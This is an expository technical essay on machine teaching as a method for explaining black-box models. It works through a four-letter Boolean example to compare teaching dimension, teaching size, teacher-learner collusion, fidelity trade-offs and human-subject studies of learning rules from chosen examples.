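The number of examples needed to teach the letter model depends on which rules the learner considers:

| What the learner takes for granted | Possible rules | A smallest teaching set for the letter model |
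|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 | All 16 inputs |
| Adding a letter never turns a yes into a no | 168 | AB, CD (yes); AC, AD, BC, BD (no) |
| The same, and at most two groups of letters lead to a yes | 72 | AB, CD (yes); AC, BD (no) |
| The letters form two pairs, and either pair leads to a yes | 3 | AB (yes) |

A learner who assumes nothing learns only about the inputs they see. In the second row, the learner can also infer from "AB gives yes" that ABC, ABD and ABCD give yes, and from "AC gives no" that A, C and the empty input give no. In the third row, one of the two groups must consist of letters from AB and the other of letters from CD. "AC gives no" rules out A alone and C alone as groups, and "BD gives no" rules out B alone and D alone, so the groups must be AB and CD.

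Goldman and Kearns give a recipe for all rules of this kind. For each group, the teacher shows an input with only that group's letters, then the same input with each letter removed in turn. In the letter model this gives AB (yes), A (no), B (no), CD (yes), C (no) and D (no). The recipe uses at most one example per letter in the formula plus one per group, here 4 + 2 = 6. That is more than this model requires, but allowing a hundred irrelevant letters in the inputs would not increase the number. The learner must know the number of groups, because these examples don't rule out a third one such as "A and C".

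A single rule can make a class of rules hard to teach. Suppose the learner thinks that the model outputs yes either on all 16 inputs or on all but one. Teaching any rule with an exception takes one example, the exception itself. But teaching "always yes" takes all 16 examples, because each one eliminates only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is one less than the number of rules, as it is here, removing some single rule lowers it to 1.

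Even a teacher who knows C may struggle to find the smallest set. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher needs the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. This is the set-cover problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Always choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules is fast, and the resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

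### What the learner's prior changes

A learner's prior reduces the teacher's work. If the learner ranks the rules and picks the highest-ranked one that fits, the teacher only has to eliminate the rules ranked above the target. In the class with exceptions, a learner who ranks "always yes" first needs no examples to infer it and one example to infer any other rule. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) describes this prior as a bias that the learner uses to prefer some rules and the teacher uses to devise the examples. A learner who considers every possible computer program needs a prior, because infinitely many programs with different behaviour fit any finite set of examples.

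The examples a teacher needs also depend on the kind of simplicity the learner prefers. For a learner who prefers formulas with the fewest letters, built from "and" and "or", the four examples in the third row of the table rule out every formula with fewer than four letters. But they also fit "(A or C) and (B or D)", which is as short as the letter model's formula and wrongly gives yes on AD and BC. If the learner ranks that formula first, the teacher must add a fifth example, "AD gives no". The learner who expects at most two groups never considers that formula, because writing it as groups takes four.

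### Teaching size

The teaching dimension counts a very long example as one. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, therefore count the length of the examples:

TS(c) = min over S of { δ(S) : Φ(S) computes c }

Here S is a teaching set, δ(S) is the number of bits needed to write it down, and Φ(S) is the program the learner infers from it, which is the shortest one that reproduces all the examples.

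They tested the idea on P3, a small programming language with seven instructions for moving along a tape, changing symbols, repeating steps and producing output. P3 can in principle compute anything other programming languages can. Its inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and an example is an input with its output. One P3 program turns 0000 into 10001. That example is enough to identify the program, but it has nine symbols. Two shorter examples, in which an empty input gives 01 and the input 1 gives 1, also identify the program and have four symbols in total.

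Some programs can't be taught with a single example. The left-shift program moves the first symbol to the end, so 10010 becomes 00101. A shorter program that drops the first symbol and always adds a 1 to the end gives the same result here, and the learner would prefer it. So the teacher shows two inputs that begin with different symbols, such as 10010 and 0100.

Counting length also makes the teacher's search manageable. There are infinitely many single examples but only finitely many sets of a given length, so the teacher can check the sets in order, starting with the shortest. Some programs never stop, so Telle and colleagues also set a time limit. In one experiment they checked 17,252 sets of up to seven symbols and found teaching sets for 5,062 programs. Only 663 of these teaching sets consisted of a single example.

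Prior knowledge can make a rule harder to teach, an effect Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) call interposition in *Conditional Teaching Size*. The learner who prefers formulas with the fewest letters can be taught "A and B" with the examples AB (yes), A (no) and B (no), which have four letters in total. But if the learner already knows the concept "at least two letters are present" and counts it as a single symbol, it will pick that concept instead, because it fits all three examples and is simpler than "A and B". The teacher then has to replace A with AC (no), which raises the total to five letters. Extra vocabulary can only help someone writing an explicit rule, who is free to ignore it, but a teacher using examples can't control which concepts the learner will try.

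### Eager and Greedy teaching

A learner can also draw conclusions from what the teacher chose not to show. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) compares a procedure called Eager, which lacks this kind of reasoning, with one called Greedy, which includes it. In both, teacher and learner rank the rules from simple to complex and the example sets from small to large.

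The Eager learner always guesses the simplest rule that fits. The Eager teacher prepares as follows:

1. Take the next smallest set of examples.
2. Find the simplest rule that fits it.
3. If that rule has no teaching set yet, assign this set to it. Otherwise discard the set.

Greedy changes the second step so that the teacher looks for the simplest rule that fits the examples *and has no teaching set yet*. The learner can reconstruct the same assignments and look up which rule the set belongs to.

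Suppose there are only two letters, A and B, and four possible rules, ranked in the order "A", "B", "A and B", "A or B". Suppose also that the teacher can show only inputs whose output is yes.

| Inputs shown | Eager learner infers | Greedy learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| AB | A | A and B |
| A and B separately | A or B | A or B |

The Eager teacher cannot teach "A and B", because the only available example is AB and the learner interprets it as "A". The Greedy learner rules out "A" because a teacher would have used the smaller input A to teach it, and rules out "B" for the same reason. It then chooses the next simplest rule that fits, which is "A and B". If the teacher could also show inputs with the output no, Eager could teach the rule too, but it would need the inputs A and B as additional examples.

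Ferri and colleagues prove that if both procedures teach a rule, Greedy never needs a larger set. They also compared the two on Boolean formulas with three variables, using sets of up to five labelled inputs:

| Formulas | Number of formulas | Different functions | Functions taught by Eager | Functions taught by Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per function | 256 | 256 | 219 | 256 |
| Up to three groups of variables | 2,952 | 246 | 170 | 246 |
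| The same, with the variables in every order | 79,158 | 246 | 170 | 189 |

When both taught a function, Greedy used a smaller set in 94%, 97% and 88% of cases, respectively. Its advantage in coverage shrinks in the last row because many formulas there are equivalent, like the four-letter and eight-letter versions of the letter model's formula. An Eager learner infers only the first of several equivalent formulas. Greedy also teaches the others, and uses for each a set that could have taught a different function.

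A person might well interpret AB as "A and B" for the same reason the Greedy learner does. But in general, the Greedy learner has to keep track of every smaller set and the rule it belongs to, which is a lot of computation even for a machine.

### Teaching sets shorter than programs

Teaching size is measured in bits, so a set of examples can be compared directly with the program it teaches. For P3, Telle and colleagues found that the examples were almost always shorter. They used an efficient code for the examples and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each instruction in a program. Ferri and colleagues found the same for Greedy. Greedy taught 6,548 programs with sets of up to six symbols, while Eager taught 2,032.

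The result supports the idea that examples can convey a rule compactly, even when the teacher could send the rule itself. Telle and colleagues add that this works when the learner has a powerful way of learning and a prior that matches the teacher's. The teacher sends less, but the learner has to do more computation. It tries programs in order of length until one reproduces the examples, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the program. A person can't search like that and may not prefer the programs that happen to be short in P3.

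There is also a limit to the saving. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo prove that, with a sufficient time limit,

K(c) ≤ TS(c) + k

where K(c) is the length of the shortest program for the target and k is roughly the length of a program for the learner. The reason is that a program containing both the learner and the teaching set can compute the target, so it is itself a description of the target. Examples can therefore be shorter than the shortest program by at most k, and a very complex rule always needs a large teaching set.

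It is uncertain how often examples are shorter than programs outside this experiment. Telle and colleagues searched only example sets of up to 15 bits for this comparison, so their results could not include short programs that need longer examples. P3 can also take two instructions, or about 5.6 bits, to print each 0 or 1 of a fixed output, so some of the programs may be long only because of how P3 works.

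In the letter model, whether a teaching set can be shorter than the formula depends on the learner. The formula has four letters. The smallest teaching set has eight letters for a learner who expects at most two groups, but only two for a learner who already knows that the letters form two pairs.

### Collusion

A teacher and learner could reduce every teaching set to a single example by agreeing on a code. For example, they could number a list of 16 rules and the letter model's 16 inputs, then let each input stand for the rule with the same number. If ABCD has the same number as the letter model's rule, "ABCD gives yes" teaches the whole model, and the label doesn't matter. Researchers call this collusion. It makes the teaching dimension meaningless, and the example would be useless as an explanation to anyone without the list.

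Goldman and Kearns exclude collusion by requiring the teaching set to work for every learner whose answer fits the examples, but this also prevents the teacher from relying on a learner's harmless preference for simple rules. Goldman and Mathias later proposed a less strict condition. A learner who infers a rule from some examples must still infer it after seeing more examples that fit it. The code fails this test because a second input would stand for a different rule. A learner who picks the highest-ranked rule that fits passes, since more examples that fit that rule can only eliminate other rules. A Greedy learner can fail because the larger set may belong to a different rule.

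In *Non-Cheating Teaching Revisited*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Telle trace a series of models that satisfy this condition while requiring fewer and fewer examples. The last is non-clashing teaching, in which the teacher may not teach two different rules with two sets of examples if both rules fit both sets. Otherwise, a learner who saw the two sets together would have to infer both rules at once. No model that satisfies the condition can have a lower teaching dimension.

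The same paper objects that the condition also forbids natural changes of mind. Someone who sees the number 3 might guess "odd numbers", then switch to "prime numbers" on seeing 29, although 29 is also odd. To see why this is reasonable, suppose the numbers go up to 30, so that there are 15 odd numbers and 10 primes, and the learner initially considers "odd" twice as likely as "prime". A random example is 3 with probability 1/15 if the rule is "odd" and 1/10 if it is "prime", and the same is true of 29. Each example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "odd" by 10/15. They fall from 2 to 1 to about 1.33 to 1 after the first example, and to about 0.89 to 1 after the second, so "prime" is now more likely.

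*Non-Cheating Teaching Revisited* therefore proposes that the learner pick the most probable rule given the examples, an approach related to the Bayesian teaching that other researchers have tried with people. Teacher and learner may share any probabilities for single examples that reflect their beliefs about the world, and the probabilities for whole sets follow from random sampling. This allows the switch from odd numbers to primes but still rules out an arbitrary code. It also requires the teacher to know the learner's probabilities. Dasgupta and colleagues show that a teacher who doesn't know which rules the learner considers, and can't test the learner along the way, may have to label every input.

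## How examples change the trade-off

An explainer who can guess how people generalise from examples does not have to label every input, and can treat explaining a black box as a teaching problem. Researchers in Bergen and Valencia take this approach in a joint project. Its publications include *On the trade-off between fidelity and teaching complexity*, a 2022 workshop paper by Håvardstun, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo, Parviainen and Telle, and a 2023 conference paper by the same five researchers. The five propose trading the complexity of the examples against the fidelity that a person achieves by learning from them.

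*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out that a surrogate only suits users who can tolerate its loss of accuracy, and that it may cause trouble where someone is legally liable for the decision. The new proposal replaces the surrogate with some of the model's actual outputs, from which the person works out a rule.

### The person as the learner

In the project description published by the Research Council of Norway, the user is the learner, and the target is the black box or a part of it. A teaching algorithm looks for a small set of labelled examples from which the user can "build her own model" of the system. The project's industrial partners, the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and BKK, want their experts to notice when a model's decision has a weak basis.

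Data becomes a common language for the user and the model only after someone finds a form of it that the user can understand. The description calls data their "natural common language" because every machine-learning model learned from data, but a model can learn from data that a person can't read. The project's work on time series started from that problem.

A 2022 master's thesis at the University of Bergen, *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI: Proof of Concept*, built such a form for a small case. The black box was a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, that had learned a Boolean rule about which letters appear in a picture. Because the network receives pixels while a person sees letters, the thesis introduced a simple shared language that describes a picture by the letters in it. A program can then list the rules a person might infer and estimate how complex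 each picture is. One such estimate is the number of letters present, which the letter model has used so far as its measure of size.

A teaching system of this kind can't ask a person about every set of examples it considers, so it needs a simulated learner. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose some inputs and ask the black box for its outputs.
2. Let the simulated learner infer a rule from these examples.
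3. Compare the rule with the black box on the inputs that matter, and add a penalty for the complexity of the examples.
4. Repeat this for other sets, and show the person the set with the best result.

The letter model has 6,885 possible sets of up to five inputs, and a computer can check them all in moments. For larger models, the system has to search selectively.

Håvardstun and colleagues gave their simulated learner a strong prior based on Karnaugh maps. A Karnaugh map is a grid of all the inputs to a small Boolean function, in which neighbouring cells differ in one feature. Engineers use it to find a short formula for the function by drawing boxes around groups of cells where the output is yes. The examples suit a real person only if that person's prior resembles the simulated learner's.

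### The two objectives compared

The objective for a surrogate, with fidelity in place of error, is to choose the g that minimises

[1 − fidelity(g)] + λ × Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is the complexity of the surrogate and λ is the price of complexity. One way to write the objective for examples in the same form is to choose the set S that minimises

[1 − fidelity(L(S))] + λ × δ(S)

where δ(S) is the example complexity of S and L(S) is the rule that the learner L infers from it. Every label in S must be the model's own output. As in the general problem of Zhu and colleagues, the explainer can instead set a budget B and look for the highest achieved fidelity among sets with δ(S) ≤ B.

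In the first objective, g appears in both the fidelity term and the penalty, because the explainer shows the person the same object whose fidelity is measured. In the second, the penalty applies to S, the data the person is shown, while fidelity is measured on L(S), the rule the learner infers from S. A complicated rule therefore gets no larger penalty than a simple one if the same amount of data conveys it.

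The second objective also introduces a learner, L. Changing L can change the fidelity of every set of examples, and therefore which set is best. The first objective has the same value for readers with different backgrounds, unless someone adjusts Ω for each of them.

Examples also change where errors arise. Rudin argued that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, since a surrogate that differs from the model makes false statements about some inputs. A set of examples contains no false statements, so any error arises when the learner extends the examples to inputs the explainer did not show. This gives the explainer some protection, since every example can be defended, but it helps the learner less, because a wrong expectation about a loan does the same harm whether the applicant read it or inferred it.

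The second objective also allows S to be something other than examples, such as a formula, a bar chart or a paragraph. L would then describe how a reader interprets it. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) takes this broader view. It proposes a framework called Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as communication meant to shift the recipient's beliefs, and uses it to analyse a wide range of explanation methods. On this view, a surrogate's fidelity is the fidelity an ideal reader would achieve by understanding it perfectly and adding nothing to it.

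### Teaching the letter model

Suppose a learner always picks the formula with the fewest letters that fits the examples. The formulas can use "and" and "or", but not "not". "Always no" and "always yes" contain no letters, and the learner assumes "always no" until an example contradicts it. The target is still the letter model, (A and B) or (C and D).

| Example added | Letters shown so far | Rule the learner infers | Agreement with the model |
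|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | always no | 9/16 |
| AB gives yes | 2 | always yes | 7/16 |
| AC gives no | 4 | B | 11/16 |
| BD gives no | 6 | A and B | 13/16 |
| CD gives yes | 8 | (A and B) or (C and D), tied with (A or C) and (B or D) | 16/16 or 14/16 |
| AD gives no | 10 | (A and B) or (C and D) | 16/16 |

The first example makes the learner less accurate. The true example "AB gives yes" rules out "always no", and the only other rule without letters is "always yes", which is right on just 7 inputs. A cautious person probably wouldn't conclude "always yes" from one case. But such a drop is possible, which makes this trade-off different from the one for surrogates. Raising the size limit never lowers the fidelity of the best surrogate, because the explainer can keep the smaller one. Adding a true example can lower the achieved fidelity, and the teacher can't take the example back once the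 learner has seen it.

"AC gives no" undoes the damage. B is the only letter that AB contains and AC lacks, so the learner infers "B". "BD gives no" rules that out and leads the learner to "A and B", which was also the best surrogate with two letters. After "CD gives yes", no formula with fewer than four letters fits, but two with four letters do. The incorrect one, "(A or C) and (B or D)", gives yes on AD and BC when the answer should be no, so showing either of those inputs rules it out.

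If the learner can't decide between the two rules, the explainer can average over them:

expected achieved fidelity = sum over rules g of P(g | S) × fidelity(g)

Here P(g | S) is the probability the learner gives rule g after seeing S. If the true rule and its rival are equally likely, the first four examples give an expected agreement of 15 inputs out of 16, and the fifth adds one input for two more letters. The fifth example adds less if the learner already favours the true rule. When the learner's prior makes the true rule three times as likely as its rival, the expected agreement after four examples is 15.5, and the fifth adds only half an input for the same two letters.

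No choice of four examples can teach this learner the model for certain. If all four outputs are the same, the learner settles on "always yes" or "always no". With one yes and three noes, each no lacks some letter of the yes-example, because adding letters never turns the model's yes into a no. Joining one such letter for each no with "and" gives a formula of at most three letters that fits all four examples. With three yeses and one no, the same construction works with "or". With two of each, take one no, pick a letter from each yes-example that this no lacks, and join the two letters with "or". Do the same for the other no, and join the two results with "and". This formula fits all four examples, has at most four letters, and is never equivalent to the letter model. The learner therefore always has a wrong rule that is at least as short as the right one.

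This learner needs at least five examples, and only 8 of the 4,368 possible sets of five lead it to the model without a tie. All 8 contain AB and CD, along with three carefully chosen examples labelled no. A teacher who picked five inputs at random would get one of these sets about once in 550 attempts.

### What the examples cost

The order in the first table is easy to follow, but it doesn't always use the fewest letters to reach a given level of agreement. The next table gives the lowest example complexity, in letters, at which the learner can reach each level. Where rules are tied, the table counts the worst of them.

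| Letters shown | A best set | Rule inferred | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | always no | 9/16 |
| 2 | AB (yes); the empty input (no) | A or else B, tied | 11/16 |
| 4 | AB (yes); A, B (no) | A and B | 13/16 |
| 8 | AB, CD (yes); AC, BD (no) | the model or its rival, tied | at least 14/16 |
| 9 | AB, CD (yes); AC, AD, B (no) | the model | 16/16 |

The last set uses nine letters instead of ten because it has the single letter B where the earlier sequence had BD. But a teacher can't build it by adding a little to the best eight-letter set. If the teacher shows AB, AC, B and CD first, the learner infers "(A and B) or D", which is right on only 13 inputs. After the fifth example, "AD gives no", the learner infers the full rule. An explainer who might be interrupted after four examples should begin with the eight-letter set, while one who is sure of having time for five can use the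 nine-letter set.

A formula is shorter than the teaching set that conveys the same rule. "A and B" has two letters and its teaching set has four, while the full formula has four letters and its teaching set has nine. If, as for the formulas, the penalty is 1 for each input on which the rule is wrong plus λ for each letter, the nine-letter set is best when λ is below 0.6, the four-letter set is best between 0.6 and 1, and showing nothing is best above 1. With formulas, using all four letters remains best until λ reaches 1.5.

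So for this model and this learner, replacing formulas with examples does not shorten the message. Someone who can read the formula should be given the formula. In the experiments with the programming language P3, teaching sets were usually shorter than programs, but those learners had a much richer language.

Changing the learner can reverse the comparison. For the model that outputs yes when at least three of the four letters are present, an explainer who lists the combinations needs twelve letters (ABC, ABD, ACD or BCD). A learner who expects a rule about the *number* of letters needs only five, in the examples "AB gives no" and "ABC gives yes", to get every input right. The second explanation is shorter entirely because of the learner's prior. A learner who builds formulas from "and" and "or" would infer "C" from the same two examples and be right on 11 of 16 inputs.

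A letter in a formula may not take the same effort to understand as a letter in an example. Readers of a formula have to work through connectives and brackets, but with examples they have to compare each one with the others to learn anything about the rule. Comparing the number of letters only shows which message is shorter.

### The limit that remains

If examples could convey any model cheaply to a suitable learner, the old conflict would be gone. Counting rules this out. Each example consists of one of the 16 inputs and one of two labels, so the number of different sets with up to four examples is

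1 + 16 × 2 + 120 × 4 + 560 × 8 + 1,820 × 16 = 34,113

where 16, 120, 560 and 1,820 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two, three and four inputs. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible models, since each input may get either output. A learner who always draws the same conclusion from the same examples can infer at most one rule from each set. Four examples can therefore teach at most 34,113 models, or 52% of them, and the rest need more.

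The argument assumes nothing about how the learner thinks. It applies even to a learner who has a perfect memory and unlimited time, or who has agreed on a secret code with the teacher. Because there can be more rules than teaching sets, Ferri and colleagues define a teacher in a way that allows some rules to have no teaching set.

Accepting lower fidelity raises the limit but does not remove it. There are 513 sets of up to two examples. If the learner may be wrong about one input, each inferred rule is acceptable for 17 models, the one it matches exactly and the 16 that differ from it on one input. Up to two examples can then teach at most 513 × 17 = 8,721 models, or 13% of all models.

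If any model is possible, the number of examples needed becomes impractically large as features are added. With 20 features that are each present or absent, there are about a million inputs and about 2^1,000,000 possible models. Whatever the learner, nearly all of these models need more than 230,000 examples, over a fifth of the inputs, because there are far fewer labelled sets of up to that size than there are models.

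*Optimal Teaching Curricula with Compositional Simplicity Priors* sets a similar limit on the teaching of programs.

These results imply little about any particular model, because the models people build are not random tables, and many of them may be simple in terms people already use. With a prior, a learner needs few examples for the rules the prior ranks highly, but by the counting argument it must then need many for others. At best, the rules that need few examples are the ones that occur in practice.

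A learner who uses only "and" and "or" can express just 168 of the 65,536 models, including the two that always give the same answer. Such a learner can't express "exactly one of A and B is present", because no formula built from "and" and "or" gives yes on A, yes on B and no on AB. The rule is simple in a vocabulary that includes "exactly one of".

The learner who knows only "and" and "or" can still come close to this model. From "A gives yes", "B gives yes" and "the empty input gives no", they infer "A or B", which is right on 12 of 16 inputs, and no formula in their vocabulary does better. But the teacher has to leave AB out of the examples, because no formula the learner can express would fit them all if it were included.

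An explainer who maximises achieved fidelity has a reason to withhold the cases that would show the learner that their way of thinking doesn't fit the model. Every example shown is true, but the learner comes away confident in a rule that fails whenever A and B occur together. For surrogates, Meske and colleagues would accept an approximate account only if the user knows that it is approximate. The same condition seems necessary here, and because the examples don't show that the learner's rule is approximate, the explainer has to say so.

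The Norwegian project also allows the explainer to target only part of the black box, which can be much easier to teach. On the 8 inputs without D, the letter model is the same as "A and B", so three examples with four letters in total lead to perfect fidelity there. The learner again has to know that the examples covered only inputs without D, because the same rule fails on CD, ACD and BCD.

### A rule that nobody else can read

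The explainer can print a surrogate, test it on thousands of inputs and file it for an auditor before anyone relies on it. The explainer can do none of this with the rule a person infers from examples. Two people may infer different rules from the same set, and neither may be able to put theirs into words.

The explainer can only test the person on new inputs. With four letters, 16 questions cover every input, but with a larger model the explainer has to draw a sample. If a learner's rule has fidelity F and the test inputs are drawn at random, the chance of answering n questions correctly in a row is Fⁿ. A learner with a fidelity of 86% would get a perfect score on 20 questions just under 5% of the time. A perfect score on 20 questions is therefore reasonable evidence of a fidelity above 86%, but equally strong evidence of a fidelity above 95% would take 59 questions. A computer can test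 a surrogate on that many inputs instantly, while a person has to sit through the questions, and so does each new user.

A simulated learner can partly substitute for checking what users conclude from an explanation. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) measured achieved fidelity by comparing people's predictions with the classifications of the model being explained. It reports that its model of the human learner predicted which explanations would bring the two closer together and which would be problematic. An explainer with a good simulation can therefore discard bad sets of examples before anyone sees them, though it still can't confirm what a particular user has concluded.

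The difficulty is serious for official purposes, because a court or a regulator needs a text that everybody can examine, and a teaching set only records which cases the explainer showed. But inspecting a surrogate also gives less assurance about users than it seems to. In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the group that saw all eight weights of the exact model had the largest error in predicting its output. An auditor could have confirmed that the explanation had perfect fidelity without discovering this error. If the purpose is to help users anticipate the model, somebody has to test the users, whether the explanation is a surrogate or a set of examples.

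### Has the complexity only moved?

A short teaching set may look like a simple explanation only because the measure of simplicity leaves out the learner's work. In the letter model, 50 rules can be written with fewer than four letters using "and" and "or", and 52, including the model itself, need exactly four. Someone who reads the formula doesn't have to search through these rules, but someone given five examples has to find the shortest of the 102 that fits them. With eight letters, more than a million different rules use each letter exactly once.

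People don't work through such lists one by one, and they may find the rule quickly if something about the examples suggests it. If nothing does, they may give up or settle for a rule that fits most of what they saw. The objective registers this as low achieved fidelity, provided that L is a realistic model of the person. It does not register a learner who succeeds after an hour of hard thinking. To count that effort, the explainer would need a third term:

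[1 − fidelity(L(S))] + λ × δ(S) + μ × (effort of inferring L(S) from S)

With this term, a larger set may be better than the smallest one. For instance, after the four examples AB, AC, BD and CD, either AD or BC is enough, but the teacher could show both because the second makes the pairing easier to see. How large μ should be and how to measure the effort are empirical questions, which we can't answer by counting letters.

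Evidence suggests that having to infer a rule matters more as the rule becomes more complex. In experiments by Sumers et al. (2023), with 416 and 568 participants, learners played a game in which they collected objects, and a Boolean rule determined which objects were good. After each of ten rounds, a teacher helped the learner with either a demonstration or words. Average scores rose from about zero to 3.3 points, so teaching worked overall, but language had the advantage over demonstration as the rules grew more complex. A teacher can use words to state part of the rule that a learner would have to infer from a demonstration.

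This comparison is a little unfair to machine teaching because people chose the demonstrations, and an algorithm might have chosen better ones. It also assumes that the teacher can state the rule, whereas someone explaining a black box often has only its outputs. When nobody has a readable rule, the choice is between showing examples and building a surrogate, which has errors of its own.

The objection that complexity has only moved is therefore right about the letter model, where the person does all the work that the formula would have saved. It is less persuasive for the rule "at least three letters", because the learner already had the idea of counting. Acquiring that idea took effort, but the learner made that effort long ago and can use the idea again for the next model.

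### Explanations in people's own terms

Håvardstun and colleagues think the main advantage of examples is that people create their own explanation in their own internal language, so the explainer doesn't have to decide whether it should be a tree, a table or a formula. With a surrogate, somebody makes that decision for everyone in advance, and a reader who thinks in other terms has to translate.

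People can reach the same predictions by different reasoning. Ferri and colleagues give the example of the powers of 2, which are also the numbers of subsets of finite sets. One person shown 1, 2, 4 and 8 may think of doubling, while another may think of counting the subsets of sets with 0, 1, 2 and 3 items. Both would predict 16 next, so a measure based on outputs would give them the same score. As with a surrogate, a perfect score does not show that either person has learned how the model computes its outputs.

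The reply also leaves the explainer with a problem that didn't arise with the surrogate. To choose good examples, the teaching algorithm has to simulate the learner, so somebody must write down, or at least guess, the person's internal language after all. "AB gives no" and "ABC gives yes" work very well for a learner who counts but poorly for one who combines letters. A learner who also uses "not" could conclude from the five examples in the first table that the model outputs yes whenever A and B are both present or both absent. That rule fits all five examples and is as short as the true one, but it is right on only 11 of 16 inputs.

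People also need to be able to use the freedom to form their own explanations. Marti-Perez and colleagues describe an earlier tool from the same line of research that let users inspect a time-series classifier and form their own mental model of it. When the researchers evaluated the tool, users without expertise were unable to take advantage of this. The finding does not apply directly to teaching algorithms, which select the cases instead of leaving users to explore. But it is a reason not to assume that people will reach a good explanation in their own terms just because nobody has imposed one on them.

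## Experiments in which people learn a model from examples

Researchers who test whether people can learn a model from examples use different measures. Some measure achieved fidelity, by comparing participants' answers with the model's outputs. Others measure task performance, by comparing participants' answers with the correct ones, and others only ask participants which explanation they prefer. These measures can disagree, since a participant may answer correctly where the model is wrong, or prefer an explanation that taught them less.

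### Letter rules and Karnaugh maps

The human studies closest to the letter model are those of Håvardstun and colleagues from 2023. Their convolutional network learned Boolean functions from images of letters in different sizes and orientations. Participants tried to identify the function from examples that a program had chosen for its simulated learner. Identifying the function is a demanding form of achieved fidelity, because anyone who succeeds can predict every output if the network computes the function it was trained on.

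The simulated learner prefers rules that look simple on a Karnaugh map. This is the map of the letter model:

| | Neither C nor D | D only | C and D | C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither A nor B** | no | no | yes | no |
| **B only** | no | no | yes | no |
| **A and B** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **A only** | no | no | yes | no |

The map wraps around, so the top row also borders the bottom row. An engineer covers the yes cells with as few boxes as possible, each a rectangle of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cells. Larger boxes need fewer conditions. A single cell takes four, such as "A and B present, C and D absent", while a box of four cells takes two. In the letter model, the yes cells form a cross, so two boxes, the row "A and B" and the column "C and D", cover them all.

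The learner who counted letters had a tie between the model and "(A or C) and (B or D)", and this prior breaks it. The rival rule fills nine cells on the map, which take four boxes to cover, so a learner who counts boxes prefers the model.

But boxes can also describe absent letters, so more rules can fit the examples. After "AB gives yes", "CD gives yes", "AC gives no" and "BD gives no", no single box fits, because any box containing both AB and CD is the whole map. Sixteen pairs of four-cell boxes do fit. One pair is the model, and another is the rule "A and B are both present or both absent". Three more examples that give no (AD, BC and the empty input) rule out the other 15 pairs. This sequence takes seven examples, whereas five were enough for the learner who didn't use "not".

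Psychological evidence suggests that people favour short rules. Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that people learn a Boolean concept more easily the shorter its shortest formula is. However, this finding concerns how hard a rule is to learn. A teacher also needs to know which rule a person will choose when several fit the examples, and length cannot predict that choice when two rules are the same length.

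Håvardstun and colleagues also studied the effect of telling participants which letters matter. Suppose the pictures may contain a fifth letter, E, that has no effect on the output. A random set of examples might be ABE and CDE, labelled yes, and AC and BD, labelled no. The rule "E" fits all four and has only one letter, but it is right on just half of the 32 inputs. A teacher who models the learner can avoid this by leaving E out of the examples. A participant who knows that only A, B, C and D matter won't consider the rule "E", so this information would probably help most when the examples are random.

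Participants identified the functions more successfully from the chosen examples than from random ones. Pairwise tests for differences between three groups of participants gave p-values of 0.0013, 0.0297 and 0.0747. The first two are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only the first remains significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

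Random examples are also a weak baseline, since the learner who counts letters rarely learns the letter model from five random inputs. Examples that a sensible person picked without an algorithm would be a stronger one.

### When a neural network is the teacher

Håvardstun and colleagues specified their simulated learner's prior by hand, but the learner can also be a neural network. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) uses two networks, a teacher that selects examples and a student that infers the concept from them. The selected examples were easier for people to interpret when the researchers first trained the student on examples that nobody had selected for teaching, then kept it fixed while they trained the teacher. Keeping the student fixed also guards against collusion, because the two networks can't develop a private code if the student no longer changes.

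In OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching*, the teacher conveys the concept "red" by showing a large red square without a border, then a small red circle with a border. Colour is the only property the two shapes share, so the student can rule out size, shape and border after two examples.

The researchers also tested the examples on people, using ten Boolean concepts. After seeing the examples, participants judged whether each of four new images fitted the concept. Two of them did, so guessing would have been right half the time on average. OpenAI reports that participants recruited through Mechanical Turk identified the right concept more often when the machine teacher had chosen the examples. But they did not learn the concepts as well as the student network did. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* suggests that people had a different prior, and in particular paid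 too much attention to colour.

The target here was the concept itself rather than a possibly mistaken model, so achieved fidelity and task performance are the same. Because the participants and the student network learned from the same kind of teaching, the gap between them suggests that a good result with a simulated learner can overestimate how much people will learn.

### Forgetful learners, highlights and order

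One reason people learn less than a simulation predicts is that they don't always discard a rule when an example contradicts it. They may forget the example or take it for a mistake. Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, use a learner model that allows for this. The learner holds one rule at a time and keeps it as long as the examples agree with it. After a contradiction, the learner picks a rule at random with probability

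P(h | S) ∝ P(h) × ν^(number of examples in S that contradict h)

where P(h) is the prior probability of the rule h and S is the set of examples seen so far. The number ν (nu) lies between 0 and 1, and the formula here uses the same value for every rule and example. If ν is 0, a single contradiction eliminates a rule. If ν is larger, the rule only becomes less likely.

Redundant examples are useful to such a learner. Suppose that after four examples the learner considers only two possibilities, the letter model and "(A or C) and (B or D)", and finds them equally likely. The example "AD gives no" contradicts the second rule. If ν = 0.2, the odds in favour of the model are now 5 to 1, which leaves a 17% chance of picking the wrong rule. An ideal learner would gain nothing from also seeing "BC gives no", but for this learner it raises the odds to 25 to 1 and lowers the chance of picking the wrong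 rule to about 4%. The smallest teaching set for an ideal learner may therefore be too small for a person.

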